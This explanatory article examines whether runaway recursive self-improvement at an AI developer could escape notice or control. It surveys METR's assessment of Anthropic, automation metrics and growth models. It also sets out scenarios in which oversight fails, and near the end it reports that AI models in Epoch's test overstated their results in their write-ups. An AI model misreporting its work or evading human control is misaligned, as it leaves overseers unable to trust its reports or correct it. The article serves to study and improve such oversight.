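# Could an AI developer set off self-improving AI that people fail to notice or cannot stop?

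## How AI models are built, and what the question asks

Recursive self-improvement means AI making more capable AI, which then does the same. The idea was a thought experiment for most of its history, but the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use those models to help build the next ones. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

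The question is whether an AI developer could set off a runaway process, which would go beyond a doubling of pace, and whether the people around it would notice in time and be able to stop it. Answering this takes some knowledge of how a company builds a model, because someone has a chance to check the work at each stage.

### Models, training and compute

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of one connection in a network of nodes. Programmers build the network and feed it examples, but they leave it to a training procedure to adjust the weights when the output is wrong. The developer can test the resulting model's abilities, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, researchers still understand the inner workings of such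 models poorly.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Then, during post-training, people or automatic checks reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and the developer alternates between adjusting the model and testing it until the test results are satisfactory. Post-training needs less computing but a lot of human labour, though machine-generated training data is reducing the labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

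The computing capacity behind all this is usually called "compute". The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 7,900 years to complete such a run, while 100,000 of these chips would need about 29 days.

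### The steps of AI research

A full training run comes at the end of a longer process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research before that run into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

An idea might be a technique that could improve performance, or a guess about why a model behaves as it does. Researchers usually have more ideas than chips to test them on, so they argue for their own and someone decides which to test. Models can already help with this choice. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

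Next someone turns the idea into an experiment, mostly by writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Coding models have made large gains in this work. The usual check is code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the shared codebase.

Running a small experiment may only involve starting a program. A large one runs on many machines, and engineers watch for signs of failure and step in when needed, often relying on rules of thumb. Whoever schedules the machines also sees that the job exists, even if they don't know what it is for.

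People then read the results, decide what they mean and use them to choose the next experiment. A model that charts the results and picks out patterns has some influence over that choice, even when a researcher makes it.

Once the developer has enough findings, it uses them in a full training run for the successor model. Approving this run is the most conspicuous approval in the sequence, because the run ties up a large number of chips for weeks. The developer then tests the model, decides whether to deploy it internally (use it inside the company), and may decide to release it. The public sees only the release, and by then the model may have been doing research inside the company for some time. Some models are never released.

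No technical constraint requires a company to keep a person at any of these points. The loop would be closed if AI proposed, carried out, evaluated and adopted the changes without needing a person at any step. Even with much less automation than that, Chan and colleagues expect people's role to shift towards verifying experiments that AI has designed and run. They also warn that researchers may start instructing coding agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) without supervising their work. By their definition, oversight requires both understanding the process and having informed control over it. A manager who approves a training run based on a summary nobody has checked takes part in that step but does not oversee it in this sense.

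### Where the worry began

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described self-improving AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. In a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In the first line of organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he says that human survival depends on building the machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

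The argument leaves open how long each round takes, how much better each machine is than the last, and what the machine needs besides intelligence. Good also thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Developers have since found a way to train capable models without understanding much about them, which makes the condition about control harder to meet.

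Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected the explosion to take AI far beyond human ability in weeks or hours. He pictured a single program that improves part of its own machinery, such as how it stores and retrieves memories. If it finds a better method, it can rewrite its own code to use it, and the improved program then works on the next problem. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which he debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008.

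The reasoning in Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) rests on two equations. When an improver of fixed ability works on something else, progress grows in proportion to time (y = mt). When the improver works on itself, the rate of progress depends on the level it has already reached (dy/dt = my), so progress grows exponentially (y = e^(mt), if it starts from 1). Yudkowsky claimed that a loop of this kind tends either to fizzle out or to explode, and that a pace comfortable for human observers would take an unlikely coincidence. He did not say that real progress would follow this curve. Elsewhere in the debate he compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.9994 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its starting size after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.0006 it grows about four-hundredfold.

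A commenter under the post objected that the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. The growth rate m can take any value, so the curve means little until someone estimates m. The objection is sound, and it matters for whether people would notice in time, because everyone could react to a process that doubles every five years but not to one that doubles every week.

Hanson's doubts were about the single program. He imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve those tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and comes out only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Despite this head start, Engelbart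 lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few key ones, and that these usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools didn't change their users' brains, whereas a program that rewrites its own reasoning changes the thing that does the inventing.

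The two views lead to opposite expectations about who would notice. In Yudkowsky's, a few programmers might be the only people in a position to notice, and they might have only an afternoon to do so. In Hanson's, progress involves many people, and he said that information leaks help keep competitors from getting far ahead of one another.

### What large data centres change

Leading AI models in 2026 are built with more resources than in two earlier scenarios for self-improving AI. One example in Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* is an AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors. Hanson, in a later passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), describes a scenario he doubts, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". The developer of a leading model may now use a hundred times as many chips as Yudkowsky's program had, each of them much faster. Its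 large staff, suppliers and electricity bills also leave traces.

Present-day models also improve differently from a program that can rewrite itself in memory. Another commenter under *Hard Takeoff* guessed in 2008 that the code of a working AI would be fairly small and already well optimised, and that the "mind" would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients. This was close to right. A present-day model has limited room to make itself cleverer by editing its own source code, because its abilities are in its weights. Improving the weights takes experiments and training, which require chips and time, so an intelligence explosion within hours looks much less likely than it did for a self-rewriting program.

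However, size is less of a safeguard than it seems. A developer can move chips it already has from serving customers to running automated researchers without constructing a new building, and outside observers may see no change. Not every improvement needs a giant pre-training run, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used. It also finds that methods for spreading work across several data centres have made many projects less dependent on one large site.

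The thousands of small insights Hanson describes might even come from inside one company. Chan and colleagues describe how many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel around the clock. The copies would still compete for the same compute, which Chan and colleagues say could limit any acceleration.

### Who might notice, and four ways it could go wrong

Staff are closest to the process. They read the code, watch the runs and may be puzzled by a result that came too easily, but each of them sees only a part. Company leaders can ask to see everything and can halt the process, but they mostly see summaries. Outsiders (auditors, governments and the public) depend on what the company publishes, what law or contract entitles them to, and what leaks.

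The measurements that Chan and colleagues recommend show how much less outsiders can see of an AI company's work than the company itself can. A company can record how its researchers spend their time and what its AI systems have permission to do. Governments could collect some of these figures confidentially. Third parties using public sources can start with headcounts and estimates of how companies divide their compute.

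Outside reviewers see less than insiders, even when a company gives them special access. METR reviewed internal performance data and interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but without most of that evidence.

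"Unnoticed" and "unstoppable" can therefore describe quite different failures:

- (a) A company hides the process from outsiders.
- (b) A small group inside the company hides it from colleagues.
- (c) The company itself fails to notice.
- (d) People notice, but cannot or will not stop it.

Case (a) requires only that the people who know keep quiet. Outsiders' limited knowledge of AI companies' work makes this somewhat easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers and the public know especially little about systems that companies use only internally, and Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, describes even a partial account of the companies' work on self-improving AI as a rare look. But companies ordinarily keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so their secrecy is not evidence that anyone has concealed a runaway.

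Case (b) is harder to bring about. The group would need enough compute to matter and would have to keep the people who allocate it from asking questions. It would also need many skilled people, though automating AI research reduces that need. Chan and colleagues warn that if research comes to need radically fewer people, a handful of them could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few internal or external checks.

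In case (c), the evidence may simply be hard to interpret, even if nobody is hiding anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This was not an undetected explosion, but it suggests that people who have the data can be unsure whether a warning threshold has been crossed.

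Case (d) covers two failures that can look alike from outside. People may lack the means to stop the process, which could require pausing one training run or shutting down every copy of a model, or they may have the means and choose not to use them. Chan and colleagues observe that a company able to oversee its research may still not do so because of cost or negligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management.

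One case can also turn into another. A company might miss the change at first, then discover it and tell no one, and later decide that stopping is too risky because a rival is making progress.

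## What counts as AI improving itself, and how far it has gone

To notice runaway self-improvement, people need to know what would count as it, but they use the term "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) describes three uses. The term can mean any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or a process that runs entirely by itself. Recursive self-improvement in the first sense began when programmers first pasted a chatbot's code into their training software, but the fully autonomous kind has not begun.

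These uses mix up how much of the work people still do with whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster. A company could remove people from the process entirely and still see progress slow down because the remaining improvements are hard to find. Progress could also speed up from year to year at a company where people remain in charge of every important decision.

### Four degrees of automation

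AI's part in AI research can range from a tool to a closed loop. The degrees differ in who makes the decisions.

| Degree | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Answers questions and writes short pieces of code | Everything else |
| Assigned tasks | Completes a task that someone has specified | Choose the task and check the result |
| Leading the work | Plans the steps, runs experiments and decides what to try next | Set the goal, supervise at a high level and decide what to adopt |
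| Closed loop | Proposes, carries out, evaluates and adopts the changes | Nothing that the process needs |

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used AI mostly as a tool between 2023 and 2025, copying snippets of code from chatbots into their text editors. More recently, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer assigned the problem to Claude, Anthropic's model, with a little text about it and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

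In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI led the work. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

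The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a case closer to an AI making its successor. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own after receiving a fairly vague prompt. But someone had decided to create Luna and asked Sol to do the post-training.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because a model's ability doesn't determine the degree of self-improvement. The same model can answer a question for one engineer and lead a week of experiments for another. Much depends on whether the company lets it start training runs, use compute or change shared code without approval.

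One way to draw Jackson's line is to imagine that all the staff go home for a month. If AI is a tool, research stops at once. If it does assigned tasks, research stops when the tasks run out. If it leads a project, research may continue until the AI reaches the goal or needs an approval. In a closed loop, research continues, and the model running it at the end of the month may not be the one that started it. By this test, a loop is also closed if someone approves every change without reading it, because a script could do the same job.

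The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, says that even partial automation of AI development matters because the larger the share of the work AI does, the more each generation shapes the next. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

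### What the "self" is

Salvaggio objects that it's unclear what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it was clearly a running program that rewrote its own code. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that today's systems don't do this and have no special insight into their own workings. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls it "easy" self-improvement when AI researchers replace human ones, and "hard" when an AI redesigns itself while keeping the same memories and goals.

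The companies are doing the easy kind of self-improvement. When Claude helps to train a successor model, Claude's own weights stay the same. The successor has different weights and may behave differently. The developer's whole research operation improves, including the models, the code, the chips and, for now, the staff, but no single model has improved itself.

This part of the objection doesn't affect the definition of a closed loop, which depends only on whether the process needs a person. But Salvaggio also argues that every such loop needs some signal to stand in for human judgement. For code and mathematics, that signal is easy to get because a program can check whether an answer is right, and developers have made large gains by using such checks in post-training. Nobody has an equally good check for whether a research direction is worth pursuing. Salvaggio notes that AI agents are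 usually copies with the same training, and he expects them to converge on the same ideas without some source of variety.

If people write a test once and leave, and the AI then adopts any successor that scores higher, the loop is closed. It produces real progress only as long as the test remains a good measure of ability. After that, the models get better at little besides the test. So the objection is a reason to doubt that a closed loop would work for long, but it doesn't rule one out. A loop with a poor test could also be dangerous, because it could keep producing models whose actual abilities nobody had checked.

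### When the loop speeds up

Better software makes AI researchers more productive, but each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas, so later discoveries are harder to make. A simple model shows which effect is stronger.

Software efficiency is the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles is called r. If AI does all the research and the developer's stock of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research labour.

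In symbols, software efficiency S is proportional to E^r, where E is the total effort so far. Effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S, so dE/dt is proportional to E^r. It follows that each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take this long:

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
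| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to slow progress before then. With r at 0.5, the AI keeps improving, but the fourth doubling takes four years.

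The value of r need not stay constant. It could be above 1 while good ideas are plentiful and fall below 1 later, and the acceleration would then fade. Whitfill and Cunningham consider the effect of more capable models on the rate of software progress the most uncertain relationship in their model of the loop.

### Whether compute is the bottleneck

The easiest assumption to challenge is that research effort grows in proportion to AI labour, because all the automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

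The size of this effect depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Suppose the two matter equally, so that research effort grows with the square root of each. Doubling the labour then raises effort by only about 41%, and with a fixed number of chips, r has to exceed 2, not 1, for progress to accelerate. If labour can't substitute for compute at all, extra researchers eventually add nothing and the loop fades however large r is.

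One reply is that better software also lets a developer run more experiments on the same chips. If efficiency doubles, a test model of a given ability takes half the compute to train, so the developer can run twice as many such experiments. This would bring the dividing line back down to 1. Anthropic has some related evidence that models can get more out of the same compute. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks for the same result in less time. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. However, a developer's main training code probably has less room for speedup than this program did. The reply also depends on experiments with smaller models being informative, because experiments on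 the largest models get bigger as the models do.

Better judgement could save compute too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best one of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, so this doesn't mean that the models have better judgement than its researchers. The increase does suggest that fewer experiments would go to waste.

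Whitfill and Cunningham consider several possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and the compute for training and running models. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic says chip production and electricity could also stall progress, but considers a stall unlikely.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam also saw no sign of a runaway acceleration in the data, but that was in September 2026, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The finding shows that AI can speed up research considerably, but it doesn't refute Naam's estimate. If AI made every researcher much faster and then stopped improving,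 progress would speed up once, then slow down as ideas became harder to find. It would take a longer record to show whether the speed-up sustains itself.

### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work behind it, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much larger. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

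Capabilities grow because developers use more training compute and improve the software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software must triple its contribution to three. If software originally contributed two thirds of the progress, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

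Software progress in turn depends on research labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute doesn't change, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes roughly 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up.

This is only what it takes to reach the faster pace. Staying there takes more, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that the necessary increase after several months of faster progress is perhaps 10 times, but warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold increase to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Both numbers describe more than a matching increase in staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

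Other estimates differ widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would need an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, which Redwood Research takes to mean about 40 times. Redwood Research thinks a speed-up of 40 times would do far more than double progress. The disagreement affects estimates of both the present pace and the strength of the self-improvement loop. If a fivefold speed-up is enough to double progress, then progress depends heavily on labour and better AI researchers would have a strong effect, but if it takes a fortyfold speed-up, most of their extra work would add little.

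The measurements of labour aren't reliable enough to settle this. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in code per engineer implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. These figures are from the first half of 2026, so they don't directly contradict the later report of 12 times.

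Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Whether better models supply that growth depends on r.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers assign most of this work to Claude, direct it and review the result.

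A better measure of the third degree is how much research AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, along with figures on oversight and compute. The company put its own share at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

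Level 5, the top level on Anthropic's scale, was still at 0%, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that AI is a quarter of the way to a closed loop. He also thinks level 5 refers to full autonomy within a task, so even 100% there might not mean that Claude was building its own successor.

OpenAI reports a similar rise in delegation. By mid-August 2026, its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy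 a system. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures of activity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in the same post that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

OpenAI's agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's figures from November. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Some of the heaviest users were spending $23,000 a day on coding agents.

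The companies have reasons to present these numbers favorably. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and stood to gain if investors believed in an acceleration. The post still argues that a crude form of self-improvement is already under way. Developers post-train their models on thousands of simulated work tasks, and AI agents increasingly help build those tasks.

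Narayanan's main objection is that delegating tasks, automating a process, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are different things, and none guarantees the next. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster, but it's unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it helps people stay in control.

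The bottleneck may still allow research to speed up a great deal. Anthropic estimates that setting research directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it's 5% and AI did the other 95% instantly, the whole process could run up to twenty times as fast, with people still making every decision about direction. If their share shrank to 1%, the limit would be a hundred times.

### Two tests of independent research

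Both the closed loop and the largest speed-ups depend on AI taking over that last part, and two tests from 2026 suggest it couldn't yet do so reliably.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), took two research questions from human-written papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. According to Salvaggio, AI agents had to answer the questions without seeing the papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents were poor at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising that an approach had failed. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the researchers recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome afterwards. Two questions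 are a very small sample, however, and the graders may have preferred approaches that resembled their own.

The research group Epoch AI set a narrower task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one.

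The software around a model can greatly affect such scores, so a low score may partly reflect that software. MINT Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a different benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the test software let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. But models have also fallen short in other tests. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents do AI research without internet access, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. In November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on Epoch's own work tasks.

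These failures are compatible with the agents' success on Anthropic's supervision problem. There, people had supplied a score, so the agents could try many variations and keep those that raised it. The questions that Kirgis and colleagues set had no such score. Epoch's test shows that a score isn't always enough, but whether there is one helps to explain why agents can do very well in one experiment and poorly in another.

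Anthropic argues that AI research seldom depends on brilliant new ideas. The important ones come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that's right, models that can't invent a new training method can still make development much faster, and a company might see rapid progress long before its AI can improve itself without human help.

The write-ups that the two models produced in Epoch's test also overstated their results, so a manager who relied on them would have thought the research was going better than it was.

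## Whether a company's own staff would notice

Managers who want to know whether research has sped up need better evidence than a model's own write-up. To notice runaway self-improvement, staff would have to see that progress has sped up and work out that AI is the cause, both early enough to act. A company might see its models improving faster but attribute this to a new data centre, or it might know that AI writes most of its code but not whether this makes its models improve faster.

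Staff need to notice that AI is improving itself before they make their next decision that would be hard to reverse, such as whether to let AI start large training runs without approval. A six-month delay in noticing does less harm when models change little in that time.

### What a company can measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation and its effects. Five of them bear directly on whether AI is taking over the work:

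| Metric | What staff would look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | Models getting better at coding, running experiments, replicating papers and picking ideas | Tests are tidier than real research, and their answers can leak into training data |
| Staff surveys | Researchers reporting larger time savings | People judge their own speed poorly and may stop counting tasks they no longer do |
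| Researchers' time | Hours moving from writing code to directing and checking AI | Tracking software can't record mental effort, and a change of priorities also moves hours |
| Compute allocation | More chips running the company's own agents | More efficient software and changes in customer demand also alter the split |
| AI permissions | AI may change shared code or start training runs without approval | Managers may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them |

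Research tests are among the easiest to run, but they become less useful as models improve. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. Another rise of that size would be impossible on the same tasks, because only 24 points remain. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its estimate of the speed-up because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for further gains to show.

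A capability index combines many benchmark results into one score, so it can outlast any single test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula behind a mathematics index. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits the formula to many models and questions at once, which puts the models on a common scale.

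If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. But improving from four units above the difficulty to five raises the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. An index therefore needs harder questions as models improve, or it too will stop showing improvements.

Measuring compute allocation doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, and companies probably already track their chips closely to control costs. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute that goes to a company's own agents with the compute that serves customers. If both double, the company may just have grown, but if only the agents' compute doubles, agents are probably doing more of the research.

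Among the other metrics, headcount is less informative than it sounds. People who do the last tasks that AI can't do become more valuable, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it needed no researchers at all. Chan and colleagues would also track the following:

- how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score
- compute's share of research spending
- AI's part in high-stakes decisions
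- how AI, people and mixed teams compare on the same tasks

The remaining four metrics are about whether staff would catch errors or sabotage: tests of the company's monitoring, tests of models for harmful tendencies, counts of defects in AI's work, and records of incidents in which AI undermined real research.

Many of these metrics rise only after the automation has happened. A bigger problem is that AI could do nearly all of the work while one human task still limits the pace. Automating that task might then speed up research dramatically but barely change the metrics. A rise in AI's share of the work from 95% to 99% would look small on a chart, even though it would raise the maximum possible speed-up fivefold.

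Staff can also watch for the wrong thing. In early 2026 Anthropic relied on research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

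### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best available test of what careful people can learn from a company's internal data. Anthropic invited the researchers, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

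METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR had benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could place such a model on the timeline using the date when most employees got access to it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

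Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument fails once these internal models are included, so employees had a better chance than outsiders of noticing a change in pace.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

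| Analysis | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. The 95% interval allows for chance variation within one way of analysing the data, whereas the wider range comes from changing the analysis. That wider range runs from almost no change in pace to almost a tripling.

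METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, so adding the other companies' scores could hide a real acceleration at Anthropic. METR also warns that the old pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger. If an index now rises 19 points a year, that is 1.9 times an old pace of 10 points a year, but only about 1.5 times an old pace of 13.

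METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but it did not calculate that figure from the index. If the guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, which would be about 1.2 times without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was.

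The people with access to the evidence did not reach a consensus. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the assessment judged that the pace had about doubled. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

METR did not find a closed loop either. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. A planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety produced no finding because Anthropic dropped it midway.

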